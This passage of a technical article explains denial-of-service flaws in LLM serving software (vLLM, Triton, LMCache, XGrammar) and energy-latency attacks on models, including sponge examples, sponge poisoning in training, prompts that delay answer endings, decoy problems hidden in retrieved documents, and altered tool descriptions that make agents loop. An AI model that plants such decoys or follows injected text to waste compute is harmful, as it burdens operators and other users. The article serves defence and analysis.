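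A project's own examples can also undermine its advice. LMCache is an add-on that lets several copies of an engine such as vLLM share KV cache data through a separate server. The server listens only locally by default. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, made the server listen on every network interface instead. Anyone who copied the example got an open port without authentication.

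The server also decoded one type of message with pickle, so a sender could run code on it, with root privileges in the official container images. This flaw, CVE-2026-105192, scored 9.8. It rests on the same assumption that only trusted workers would connect, though it doesn't involve tensor shapes. No fix existed when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published nine days later, lists only versions before 0.5.6 as affected.

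This advice would not have protected Triton, because an operator could have blocked every internal port and still been vulnerable. The private memory region has no port, since only processes on the same machine can open it. Wiz's attack chain began with an ordinary request to Triton's client-facing interface, and Triton then accessed the private memory on the client's behalf.

vLLM had a milder case of the same problem. The Hacker News reports that before version 0.30.0, a malformed field in a single request could crash the engine if it used LMCache's separate server. The attacker never had to contact that server, because vLLM received the bad value through its public interface.

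A gateway in front of Triton, which NVIDIA recommends, could have helped by limiting request size. It could also have blocked remote clients from registering shared memory. They have little use for this feature because they can't create a region on the server's machine. But the operator would have had to think of these rules before anyone knew about the flaw. Triton could have prevented the second step itself with one check of whether the name belonged to its own private region.

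## Small requests that force large memory or processor use

Most of the flaws described so far begin with a false value, but a request can be consistent in every detail and still need more memory or processor time than the server has. Such a request takes an attacker little effort when a few bytes in it represent a large amount of data or work.

The amplification factor is the resources the server uses to process a request divided by the resources the attacker uses to send it, with units stated for both. A server that uses 16 bytes of memory for every 6 bytes it receives has a factor of about 2.7 bytes of memory per byte received. A server that uses ten seconds of processor time on a 1,000-byte request has a factor of 10 milliseconds per byte.

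With a factor of 1, an attacker would have to send data for 53 minutes to fill 400 GB of memory over a one-gigabit connection. An operator could notice the traffic, and an ordinary limit on request size would stop the attack. With a large enough factor, the attack fits into one network packet.

### Sparse tensors

A dense tensor has a factor close to 1. The client has to send every element it declares, because a well-designed server rejects a tensor whose data is shorter than its shape requires. A sparse tensor's data is normally much shorter than its shape suggests, so the server can't use that test.

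Suppose a client sends a sparse tensor of shape (100,000, 1,000,000) with a single non-zero element, and the server expands it into 32-bit numbers:

100,000 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000,000 elements

100,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 400 GB

The payload contains two dimensions, two coordinates, one value and some information about the format, which together take up a few hundred bytes. If it is 400 bytes long, each byte sent results in a billion bytes of memory use. Making one dimension ten times larger raises this to ten billion and hardly changes the payload's length.

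Overflow and index checks don't catch this, because the number of elements fits into 64 bits and the one index can lie within the declared shape.

The effect of a large memory request depends on the operating system. In its usual configuration, Linux refuses a single allocation larger than the machine's total memory, so the program can return an error. It often grants a smaller one even when other data already fills most of the memory, because it supplies physical memory only as the program writes to the allocation. If memory then runs out, Linux kills a process, usually one of the largest. A declared size somewhat below the machine's total memory can therefore do more damage than one far above it.

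According to vLLM's security guide, the server now compares the expanded size with a limit before the conversion, so it never allocates the memory. The same limit covers embeddings that represent prompts, images, audio and video. The server could also reject the tensor above by comparing its last dimension with the model's hidden size, but it would have to do this before expanding the tensor. This check is not enough by itself, because with a hidden size of 4,096, a tensor of 100,000 rows passes and still needs 1.6 GB, and a client can send several at once. The number of rows needs its own limit, such as the length of the longest prompt the model accepts.

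### How tiny chunks crashed Triton

An amplification factor of 2.7 was enough to crash Triton through two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how a new engineer at the security company found them during a training exercise.

The engineer ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool that looks for risky patterns in source code without running it. A publicly available rule flagged several uses of `alloca`, a C function that reserves memory on the stack. The stack is a small area of memory, usually limited to about 8 MB on Linux, where a thread keeps the local variables of the functions it is running.

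Triton's web server used `alloca` to allocate 16 bytes of stack memory for each segment in which its HTTP library had stored a request. A typical request occupies one segment, so the engineer at first considered the problem theoretical.

HTTP's chunked transfer encoding made the attack practical. It lets a client send the body of a request in pieces without stating the total length, and the standard sets no limit on the number of pieces. A chunk that carries one byte of data takes up six bytes, because it also includes its own length and two line breaks. A client that sent many such chunks could make the library store each one as a separate segment, which used 16 bytes of stack. A 3 MB request holds about 500,000 of these chunks, which need 8 MB of stack, enough to crash a server with default settings.

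The factor was low, but the stack is thousands of times smaller than a server's main memory. On the heap, the much larger area for dynamically allocated blocks, 8 MB would have been negligible. NVIDIA's fix moves the list to the heap and returns an error if the allocation fails. Each chunk still takes 16 bytes, so operators still need to limit request size.

The affected code handled ordinary inference requests as well as several administrative ones, and Triton requires no login for most of these requests by default. At least one of the bugs had been in the code for more than five years. NVIDIA fixed both in version 25.07, which also stopped Wiz's attack chain, and added tests to keep the pattern from returning.

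Each flaw scored 9.8, which implies that an attacker could read and change data as well as stop the server. A flaw that only lets an anonymous attacker crash a server over a network scores 7.5. The engineer showed only a crash. A test program then tried many arrangements of chunks and recorded the state of the server after each crash. Some arrangements gave a degree of control over memory, but none led to running code.

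Trail of Bits nevertheless calls code execution a realistic outcome. It cites Wiz's attack as support, but the comparison is weak because Wiz exploited different bugs in a different part of Triton. A better reason for caution is that one very large stack allocation can jump over the inaccessible area that operating systems place next to the stack to catch overruns, and land in other memory. The 9.8 score is best understood as a worst case that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

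### Parameters that multiply the work

Some request fields multiply the work a server must do. vLLM's best_of field made the server write several candidate answers and return only the best. A client could receive one short answer after the server had written thousands, so the size of the response did not reflect the work done. OSV's *CVE-2024-8939* (2024) reports that when the value was large, the server did not handle timeouts or resource exhaustion and stopped responding. The developers fixed this in version 0.5.0.post1.

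The n field, which returns all the answers, had a similar flaw until version 0.19.0. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* traces this one, CVE-2026-34756, through three stages:

1. The request parser accepted any integer.
2. A later check rejected values below 1 but set no upper limit.
3. The engine ran a loop n times and made a copy of the request on nearly every pass.

Suppose each copy and its accompanying data take up 2 KB. Changing n from 1 to 10,000,000 then adds seven characters to the request and 20 GB to the server's memory use. Memory use is proportional to n, so it grows exponentially with the number of digits in n. According to OSV, memory use rose by gigabytes per second until the operating system killed the process.

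The server stopped responding before that. vLLM's API server handles its connections in an event loop, a single thread that works on one task until that task has to wait, then switches to another. The copying loop contained an instruction that permits a switch, but Python switches there only if the step has to wait, and adding a copy of the request evidently did not require waiting.

The blocked event loop could not answer health checks either. Kubernetes and similar systems send these "liveness probes" to check that a program still works, and normally restart it after several failures. A restart would stop the attack but also cut off everyone else's requests. The event loop was blocked before the request reached the scheduler, so the limit on tokens per pass gave no protection.

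OSV's text describes the attacker as unauthenticated, but its score is calculated for an attacker with an ordinary account, which lowers it from 7.5 to 6.5. Either can be right, since vLLM requires an API key only if the operator has set one. The server now has a configurable maximum for n and rejects larger values before they reach the engine.

Moving slow work out of the event loop also helps. vLLM can now decode prompt embeddings in a separate thread pool, so the event loop can keep answering health checks. Decoding uses as much memory as before, so a size limit is still needed.

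OffSeq lists another missing limit of this kind in LMDeploy, also a serving engine. The flaw, CVE-2026-137657, was published on 26 November 2026 and lets an attacker exhaust memory without logging in. It scores 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.1. As of 27 November, OffSeq had found no public exploit code and no attacks.

### Compressed images, audio and video

Compression gives ordinary files a high amplification factor. A picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels with three bytes per pixel takes up 1.2 GB of memory once decoded. If the whole picture is one colour, PNG can compress it about a thousandfold, to little more than a megabyte. A server that converts the pixels to 32-bit numbers before shrinking the picture needs another 4.8 GB.

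A "decompression bomb" is a small file that expands to a very large size when decoded. Limiting file size does little to stop one, as a flaw in vLLM's speech transcription shows. The server rejected audio files larger than 25 MB but set no limit on the size of the decoded audio. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3404* (2026) reports that a 25 MB Opus file expanded to about 14.9 GB, a factor of almost 600. At four bytes per sample and 48,000 samples per second, that is more than 21 hours of single-channel sound. OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) lists vLLM 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version.

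The server also applied the 25 MB limit too late. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026), it read the entire upload into memory before comparing its size with the limit. The server would have rejected a 50 GB upload, but it would have needed 50 GB of memory first. The factor here is only about 1, so the attacker has to send a lot of data. OSV's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) notes that the result depends on the installation's memory limits. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.24.0.

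vLLM made the same mistake with text. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes two endpoints that turn lists of tokens from a client back into text. Before version 0.26.0 they did the conversion without first applying any of the limits on length, so a logged-in client could use up processor time and memory and make the server produce an enormous response.

vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video by default, but one path through its code skipped this limit. A client can also send a video as a series of JPEG pictures encoded as text, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34755* (2026) explains that the function for this format decoded every picture. A Full HD frame takes up 6.2 MB after decoding, so 32 frames need about 200 MB, but 5,000 need 31 GB. A limit on pixels per picture would not have helped, because each picture can be within that limit. The flaw affected versions from 0.7.0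 until 0.19.0.

NVD's *CVE-2026-5497 Detail* (2026) apparently describes the same flaw under a second number, which the bug-bounty platform huntr.dev assigned two months later. Both records name the same function and the same missing limit. But NVD's description gives the affected versions as "0.8.0 and later", with no end version, so a scanner that relied on it could report a repaired server as vulnerable.

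The most recently disclosed of these flaws, CVE-2026-116177, removed a working limit on image size. vLLM decodes images with Pillow, a Python library that limits the number of pixels in an image through a setting shared by the whole process. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the code that prepares images for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models, overrode this setting when it started. An attacker could then exhaust the server's memory without logging in. Versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x are affected. Probably only servers that load a Nemotron-VL model were vulnerable, since other servers have no reason to start that code.

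A process-wide setting also caused one of vLLM's flaws with sparse tensors, where two loads switched the checks on and off for each other. In both cases, code written for one purpose changed a protection that the rest of the process relied on. Passing the maximum as a function argument would avoid this problem.

Ferris argues that the score of 7.5 understates the danger because GPU servers are expensive and slow to restart. The point is fair, but CVSS already gives the loss of availability its top value, high, and cannot record how long a model takes to load. Ferris also says that the patch came out in the week of the article, 26 October. It must be older, since in August Lutra Security's record of the token flaw already listed a later version, 0.26.0, as fixed. Operators who update regularly would therefore have had the patch before they could read about the flaw.

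### Regular expressions

A client can also occupy the processor before the model computes anything. For structured output, the client sends a JSON schema, a regular expression or a grammar that describes the format of the answer. The server compiles this into rules that determine which tokens the model may produce next. Because the client's text works like a small program, it is hard to predict from its length how long it will take to compile.

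A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Many programs match text to a pattern by backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the text and, if it fails, go back to the last choice and try another. This can take an extremely long time when the pattern contains a repetition inside a repetition.

Take a pattern that requires one or more groups, each made up of one or more letters "a", and then a "b". The text "aaa" does not match, because it has no "b". But a simple matcher has to try every way of dividing the letters into groups before it can be sure:

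- aaa
- aa, a
- a, aa
- a, a, a

The three letters have two gaps between them, and each gap either separates two groups or does not, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible groupings. A text of k letters has k − 1 gaps and therefore 2^(k − 1) possible groupings, so each additional letter doubles the work.

| Letters | Ways to divide them | Time at 100 million attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 5 microseconds |
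| 20 | 524,288 | 5 milliseconds |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 549,755,813,888 | 1.5 hours |
| 50 | 562,949,953,421,312 | 65 days |

A faster processor hardly helps, because one that ran a thousand times as fast would take as long to process 50 letters as the slower one takes to process 40.

Other programs avoid backtracking by first converting the pattern into an automaton, a table of states with instructions for moving between them. They then read each character of the text only once. But the conversion itself can take a lot of memory and processor time. For example, a one-line pattern can accept any text with an "a" exactly 20 characters from the end. Because the text could end at any point, the automaton has to keep track of which of the last 20 characters were an "a". This takes 2^20 states, more than a million.

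vLLM compiled clients' regular expressions without a time limit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) describes the flaw in two of the libraries that vLLM can use for structured output, XGrammar and Outlines. vLLM passed the pattern to XGrammar without any test. For Outlines it rejected patterns with certain unsupported features, but did not estimate how large the automaton would become. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.7 and lists versions before 0.24.0 as affected.

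GitLab attributes the problem to exponential growth in the number of states. That explanation may be incomplete, because its example is a nested repetition like the one above, which has an automaton of only a few states and is a standard example of slow backtracking. A time limit works whatever the cause.

The fix in version 0.24.0 missed a third library, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* calls the omission a "missed sibling" of the earlier flaw. Until version 0.26.0 extended the time limit to this library, a single request could keep a processor core busy and hold up structured output for other users. A single shared function could prevent a fourth case, as with llama.cpp's RPC server.

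An older flaw looks similar but has a different cause. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) reports that an invalid regular expression crashed vLLM in versions from 0.8.0 until 0.9.0. The description uses the term "ReDoS", which normally means a slow regular expression, but the record classifies the flaw as an uncaught exception. The pattern failed quickly and the server didn't handle the error, so a time limit would not have prevented the crash. The same is true of CVE-2025-48942, an equivalent flaw involving JSON schemas.

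### Grammars, schemas and chat templates

A grammar is a set of rules that can refer to one another, so it can describe nested structures such as JSON, which regular expressions in the strict sense cannot. XGrammar's record from 2025 and 2026 includes four ways a client's grammar or schema can exhaust a server.

If a grammar rule refers to itself before it has matched any text, a simple parser follows the reference forever. GCVE's *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (2025) reports infinite recursion in XGrammar before version 0.1.21. According to the advisory, the problem deserved a security advisory even though it was already public as an ordinary bug report, because several tools pass their users' grammars to XGrammar and anyone could easily trigger it.

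Other requests finish, but far too slowly. XGrammar 0.1.23 took minutes to process a grammar small enough to fit in most models' context windows, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025). Version 0.1.16 had handled the same grammar well. GitLab suspects a new parser, while OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) attributes the slowdown to a new optimizer that was very slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters. The grammar contained a very long list of permitted values, which a legitimate customer might also send, for instance to restrict answers to the names in a product catalogue. Version 0.1.24 fixed the problem.

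Deep nesting can use up the stack, as Triton's chunks did. A recursive parser calls itself for each level of nested brackets, and each call takes stack space. If each call needs 200 bytes, 40,000 levels use 8 MB of stack, though the brackets take only 80,000 bytes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) records a crash caused by nesting in XGrammar versions before 0.1.32. The usual remedy is to count the levels and return an error at a fixed depth.

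The fourth way needs many requests, each harmless on its own. XGrammar caches compiled grammars to avoid compiling the same one twice. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Xgrammar package* explains that this cache had no maximum size, so a client who sent many small requests, each with a different JSON schema, could eventually fill the server's memory. If each compiled schema took up one megabyte, ten requests per second would use 100 GB in less than three hours. Limits on individual requests would not stop this, so the cache itself needs a maximum size and has to discard old entries when it is full.

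Chat templates carry a similar risk. A chat template is a short program, usually in the templating language Jinja, that joins the messages of a conversation into one prompt. It normally comes with the model, but a server may let clients supply their own. A template can contain nested loops, and three nested loops of 1,000 steps each run the innermost instruction a billion times. If that instruction adds text to the prompt, memory use grows too. Few clients need their own template, so an operator can usually refuse client templates altogether. Where clients do need one, the server has to limit the template's running time and the length of the resulting prompt.

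### The missing limits

| What the client controls | Resource used | Growth | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared shape of a sparse tensor | Memory | Product of the dimensions, almost regardless of payload length | Expanded size, checked before conversion |
| Number of HTTP chunks | Stack | 16 bytes per chunk | Size of the stack allocation |
| best_of | Time to generate answers | Proportional to the value, so tenfold for each further digit | Maximum value and a time limit |
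| n | Memory and the event loop | Proportional to the value, so tenfold for each further digit | Maximum value |
| Width and height of a picture | Memory | Product of the two | Number of pixels, for every model |
| Length of a compressed recording | Memory | Proportional to the number of samples | Decoded size |
| Size of an upload | Memory | Proportional to the upload | Size check during reading |
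| Number of video frames | Memory | Proportional to the number of frames | Frame count, for every format |
| Regular expression | Processor time | Up to exponential | Compilation time |
| Length of a grammar | Processor time | Minutes for some long grammars | Length and compilation time |
| Nesting depth | Stack | Proportional to the depth | Maximum depth |
| Number of different schemas | Memory | Proportional to the number of requests | Cache size |
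| Loops in a chat template | Processor time and memory | Product of the lengths of nested loops | Running time and output length |

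## Inputs that make the model compute for longer

A client's regular expression can keep a server busy before the model starts. Ordinary text or a picture can keep it busy while the model runs, even when every shape, index and size in the request is valid. Security researchers call this an energy-latency attack. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists it among eleven known types of attack on AI systems.

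Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced this attack in *Sponge Examples* (2020). They noticed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. A sponge example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make the network use as much time and energy as possible. A limit on request size doesn't stop it, because the input is no larger than a normal one.

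### Longer sequences and fewer zeros

Sponge examples can work by lengthening the token sequences a model has to process. A tokenizer splits common words into few tokens, but rare or misspelled words into many. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and a single typing error raises this to seven. Longer outputs also require more computation, because a translation model has to run again for each token it produces.

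These inputs can also work by reducing activation sparsity. An activation is a number that one layer of a network passes to the next, and sparsity is the share of these numbers that are zero. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros reduces this saving.

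The researchers mostly used a genetic algorithm to find sponge examples. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much time or energy the model uses on each one, and keeps the top tenth. It then combines pairs of these, makes a few random changes and repeats. An attacker who can only send requests and time the answers can use this method too. For images, the researchers also used a gradient method, which calculates how to change each pixel to make the activations larger. This requires the model's weights, and it doesn't work directly on text because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

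### Thirtyfold increases on language tasks

The table shows how much energy a GPU used for random text and for sponge examples, compared with natural text of the same length. The researchers had full access to the models in these tests.

| Task | Input size | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
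| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

For the German model, energy per input rose from 28 to 875 joules, and translation took 26 times as long. On the pronoun task, random text alone produced half of the effect, so an attacker would hardly need to search for effective inputs.

Sponge examples were much weaker against models other than the one used to create them. Examples created with one translation model increased its running time and energy use by factors of 26 to 43, depending on the hardware and which of the two was measured. The same examples increased the time and energy use of three other translation models by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3.

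The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure translator, whose model they knew nothing about. Using only response times, they found 50-character inputs that took up to six seconds to translate, compared with an average of one millisecond for natural text. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

That is a factor of 6,000, but the six-second figure is more reliable evidence than the ratio, because Azure may have answered the normal inputs from a cache. The researchers suspected this from other signs, and the average of one millisecond also suggests it, since translating a normal sentence on their own GPU took roughly 50 to 300 milliseconds.

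### Images and chips that skip zeros

An image classifier normally scales every picture to a fixed size and passes it once through the same layers, so an attacker can't lengthen the computation. The attacker can only reduce the number of zeros in it, which raises energy use on chips that skip zeros. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by just 1% to 3% on a simulated chip of this kind. On GPUs, the differences were too small to observe reliably.

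The chip sets an upper limit on the effect. In the simulation, ResNet-18, a small classifier, used 87.1% as much energy on natural images as it would have used on a chip that skips nothing. An image that produced no zeros could raise this to at most 100%, an increase by a factor of about 1.15. The best sponge examples reached 89.9%, about 3% more energy than natural images used.

The attack has no effect on a chip that doesn't skip zeros, because the chip does all the multiplications anyway. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual GPU kernels generally don't skip scattered zeros. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for phones and other devices with specialised chips.

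An attacker can get most of the effect on images without any search. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that sponge images tend to have large areas of a single colour, and worked out why. The first layers of a classifier apply a convolution, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, then batch normalization, which rescales and shifts the result, and then ReLU. As a simplified example, suppose the convolution subtracts each pixel from the next and batch normalization only adds 0.5.

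| Pixels | After convolution | After batch normalization | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 5, 9, 2, 8 | 4, −7, 6 | 4.5, −6.5, 6.5 | 4.5, 0, 6.5 |

The flat row of pixels gives values close to zero, so a small upward shift makes all of them positive and ReLU sets none of them to zero. The varied row gives a wider range of values, so some stay negative after the same shift. Batch normalization can also shift values downwards, but Müller and Quiring found this less common in the networks they examined.

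In ResNet-18, about 59% of activations after ReLU were non-zero for natural images, 67% for sponge images from either of the older methods, and 71% for almost uniform images. The almost uniform images beat both older methods on three of seven networks and came within three percentage points of the better one on the other four. Making one image with the older methods took 23 to 136 minutes, depending on the network, while making an almost uniform image took practically no time.

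Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero activations, not energy. But the small energy increases in the original experiments suggest that processing a flat image would take only slightly more energy than processing a normal one. Photographs with a lot of sky or water can also be flat, so a device has to handle such inputs anyway.

Sparsity matters more in spiking neural networks, whose units exchange short pulses, because the chips built for them work mainly when a pulse arrives. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) presents attacks that cause extra pulses. Gu and colleagues report that changes tailored to each input raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while a single change applied to all inputs raised it by a factor of at most 1.24. They estimated energy use from these counts and did not measure it on a chip.

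An attacker can also build the effect into the model during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls a few of the training updates, such as a contractor who trains the model, can make it produce fewer zeros on every input, so nobody has to send a special request. Gu and colleagues reported that energy use rose by a factor of at most 1.57, again on a simulated chip, with accuracy within three percentage points of the original. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing a poisoned model may be too expensive for most users.

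### Networks that do less work on easy inputs

Some networks save time by adapting the amount of computation to the input. A multi-exit network checks its confidence after certain layers and stops once it has a confident answer. An attacker can look for inputs that keep the confidence low, so that the network always runs all its layers. Gu and colleagues report up to fivefold slowdowns for language models of this type.

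Many large language models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. An engine may spread the experts over several GPUs. If a prompt sends all its tokens to the same experts, a few GPUs do all the work. Gu and colleagues describe an attack, RepetitionCurse, that used this imbalance to make Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, take about three times as long to respond.

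A large slowdown in one part of a system can be much smaller for the system as a whole. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes that stage A times slower, Gu and colleagues give the slowdown of the whole system as

1 + f × (A − 1)

SlowTrack is an attack on the software that follows moving objects in a self-driving car's camera images. It made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. These figures are consistent if tracking normally takes about 6% of the system's running time, since 1 + 0.06 × 453 is about 28.

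### Delaying the end of an answer

A language model does roughly the same work for each token it generates, so the total work grows with the answer's length. The answer ends when the engine picks the end-of-sequence token, which has some probability at each step. If this probability were constant, the average length would be 1 divided by the probability. A probability of 0.2% would give an average of 500 tokens, and 0.00625% would give 16,000. In real models the probability varies and rises at natural stopping points, but an attacker who can lower it still gets longer answers.

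*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) presents Engorgio, a method that uses a model's weights to find prompts that make it compute for longer. On 6 base models and 7 fine-tuned ones, requests with these prompts took 2 to 13 times as much computation as normal. Gu and colleagues report that most answers reached more than 90% of the maximum length. Prompts made for a base model also worked on fine-tuned versions of it, but made their answers only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Finding one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters took less than three minutes on a high-end GPU.

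If an answer always runs to the maximum length, the reported increase in computation depends mostly on that maximum. If a normal answer has 300 tokens, the same prompt would require four times as much computation under a limit of 1,200 tokens and thirteen times as much under a limit of 3,900. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute such increases to the server's settings as much as to the attack. They cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

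The method's prompts look like gibberish, and *ReasoningBomb* (2026) notes that a filter can easily detect them by measuring how improbable the text is. The attacker's influence on the end-of-sequence token also fades as the answer gets longer. A newer attack, LoopLLM, avoids this fading by getting the model to repeat itself. In the LoopLLM paper's tests, outputs reached over 90% of the maximum length, compared with about 20% for methods that only delay the end-of-sequence token. That 20% is far below Engorgio's own results, perhaps because the maximum lengths differed.

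Images can also lengthen the answers of models that describe images in words. Gu and colleagues report that the Verbose Images attack made the answers of four such models about eight times as long on average. This adds far more computation than reducing the number of zero activations in an image classifier.

### Provoking long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps as ordinary output tokens before they answer, and harder problems usually lead to more of these tokens. An attacker can therefore give the model a problem that takes a long time to work through, without needing to interfere with the end-of-sequence token.

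*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker puts decoy problems into a web page or document and never contacts the model. When an application retrieves that text to answer a user's question, the model works on the decoys as well. The user still gets the expected answer, so the attack may go unnoticed, and the application's operator pays for the extra tokens. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens up to 46-fold on one set of questions, up to 27-fold and 12-fold on two others, and up to 12.7-fold for coding agents.

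These are maximum values, and the largest came from generic decoys. Gu and colleagues give a maximum of 7.8 for decoys that fit the surrounding text. Filtering and rephrasing the retrieved text were largely ineffective as defences.

*ReasoningBomb* tests prompts that an attacker sends directly. Gu and colleagues report that these prompts produced answers averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as the answers to normal questions. They also report an amplification factor, in the sense used in the previous section, of 286.7 output tokens per prompt token. The comparison with normal questions is more useful to an operator, because ordinary short questions to a reasoning model also produce many output tokens per input token.

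Attackers can prepare such prompts on one model and use them on another, so they don't need the target's weights or any trial queries to it. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) used a genetic algorithm to create prompts on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and then sent them to other models. Answers became 4.4 times as long on Qwen3-Thinking, 3.9 times on OpenAI's commercial model o3 and 7.1 times on DeepSeek-R1.

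In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for such inputs on the target model itself, using only the length of its answers as feedback. They tested eight models through a commercial service, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted an attack as successful if the answer reached 4,096 tokens. The search took between a few minutes and an hour per model. At June 2025 prices, it cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

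An answer of 4,096 tokens is not very long for a reasoning model. If 18,759 tokens is six to seven times the normal length, a normal answer in those tests had around 3,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but the 4,096-token threshold is less informative for reasoning models than for models that usually give short answers.

Li and colleagues' prompts transferred poorly between models. Other Llama models produced fewer than 800 tokens in response to prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts worked much better on models from other families fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the weakness comes from that data and not from the model's architecture. The inputs in *Inducing Overthink* may transfer better because they started from mathematics problems, which any reasoning model will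 try to solve.

*Chatter Attack* (November 2026) lists three groups that might want to do this: malicious users, business competitors, and untrustworthy intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to a model and could alter them on the way.

### The cost of one long answer

Suppose an attack lengthens an answer from 500 to 16,000 output tokens, a factor of 32. Suppose the GPU handles 40 requests at once and generates 2,000 tokens per second in total, or 50 per request. The table uses the price Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $10 per million output tokens.

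| | Normal answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 16,000 |
| Time to complete | 10 seconds | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| Share of GPU time | 0.25 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Price | $0.005 | $0.16 |

A rate limit that counts only requests doesn't distinguish long answers from normal ones. If a service allows each user ten requests per minute, ten normal answers use 2.5 seconds of GPU time per minute, about 4% of one GPU. Ten long answers use 80 seconds per minute, which is more than one GPU can provide.

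The attacker would have to pay the provider $1.60 per minute for this, or $96 per hour. The attack does more harm when someone else pays. The attacker might use a free service or a flat-rate subscription, or hide decoys in a document so that an application's operator gets the bill.

The figure of 8 seconds is probably too low, because the example assumes that every token takes the same time. The model has to read the KV cache of all earlier tokens for each new one, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length. If the prompt is short, an answer 32 times as long requires about 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as much reading.

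### Weights, output limits and loaded servers

The older attacks mostly assumed that the attacker had the model's weights. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 published attacks that target a running model. Of these, 16 start from full access, although six of the 16 also produce inputs that transfer to other models. Many of these results matter little to a service that keeps its model secret. The attacks on reasoning are a more serious concern because several of them work without the weights.

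An output limit reduces the damage from any attack that depends on a single long answer. If normal answers have 500 tokens and the limit is 1,000, no prompt can more than double the output. A limit close to the normal output length would prevent most of the thirtyfold increase on translation models and most of Engorgio's effect. Reasoning models are harder to protect this way because some legitimate questions need tens of thousands of tokens.

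A limit on output length doesn't stop attacks that change the number of zeros in a network or the choice of experts. It also doesn't limit how often an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly, calls the model for one task. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Beyond Max Tokens, which changes the descriptions of an agent's tools so that the agent makes a long series of calls. A single task could use more than 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as normal, even if each answer was short.

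Longer answers don't necessarily make a service unavailable to others, so Li and colleagues tested this on their own server, which ran a model of 8 billion parameters on four older gaming GPUs. They sent it ten attack prompts per minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so prompts arrived much faster than it could finish them. After 80 prompts, the server ran out of GPU memory and many requests failed.

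The researchers then tested different output limits. A limit of 1,024 tokens hardly helped, and the server still slowed down a lot with a limit of 256. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable. They concluded that output limits are not a practical defence, because such short answers would be useless to most people.

Their figures suggest that the server was simply very slow. Ten 256-token answers per minute amount to about 43 tokens per second, and ten 128-token answers to about 21. A server that slows down at 43 tokens per second can't serve even a few ordinary users, and ten normal questions per minute with answers of that length would probably have slowed it about as much. The test doesn't show that output limits would fail on a server with more capacity.

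A second test used a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, on eight data-centre accelerators with 64 GB of memory each. The software handled requests in the order they arrived. At ten attack prompts per minute the service again collapsed, and a detector for repetitive answers only delayed the collapse by a few dozen prompts. This test is better evidence than the first because the hardware was suitable for the model. But a first-come, first-served queue is easy to attack, and continuous batching makes such attacks less effective because new requests don't have to wait for a long answer to finish. For ethical reasons the researchers did not try to overload any commercial service, so their results don't show whether ten requests per minute would noticeably affect one.

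## Requests that slow or crash other users' requests

A long answer costs the operator money, but it harms other users only if they have to wait for it. Whether they do depends on how the serving engine shares the GPU and its memory.

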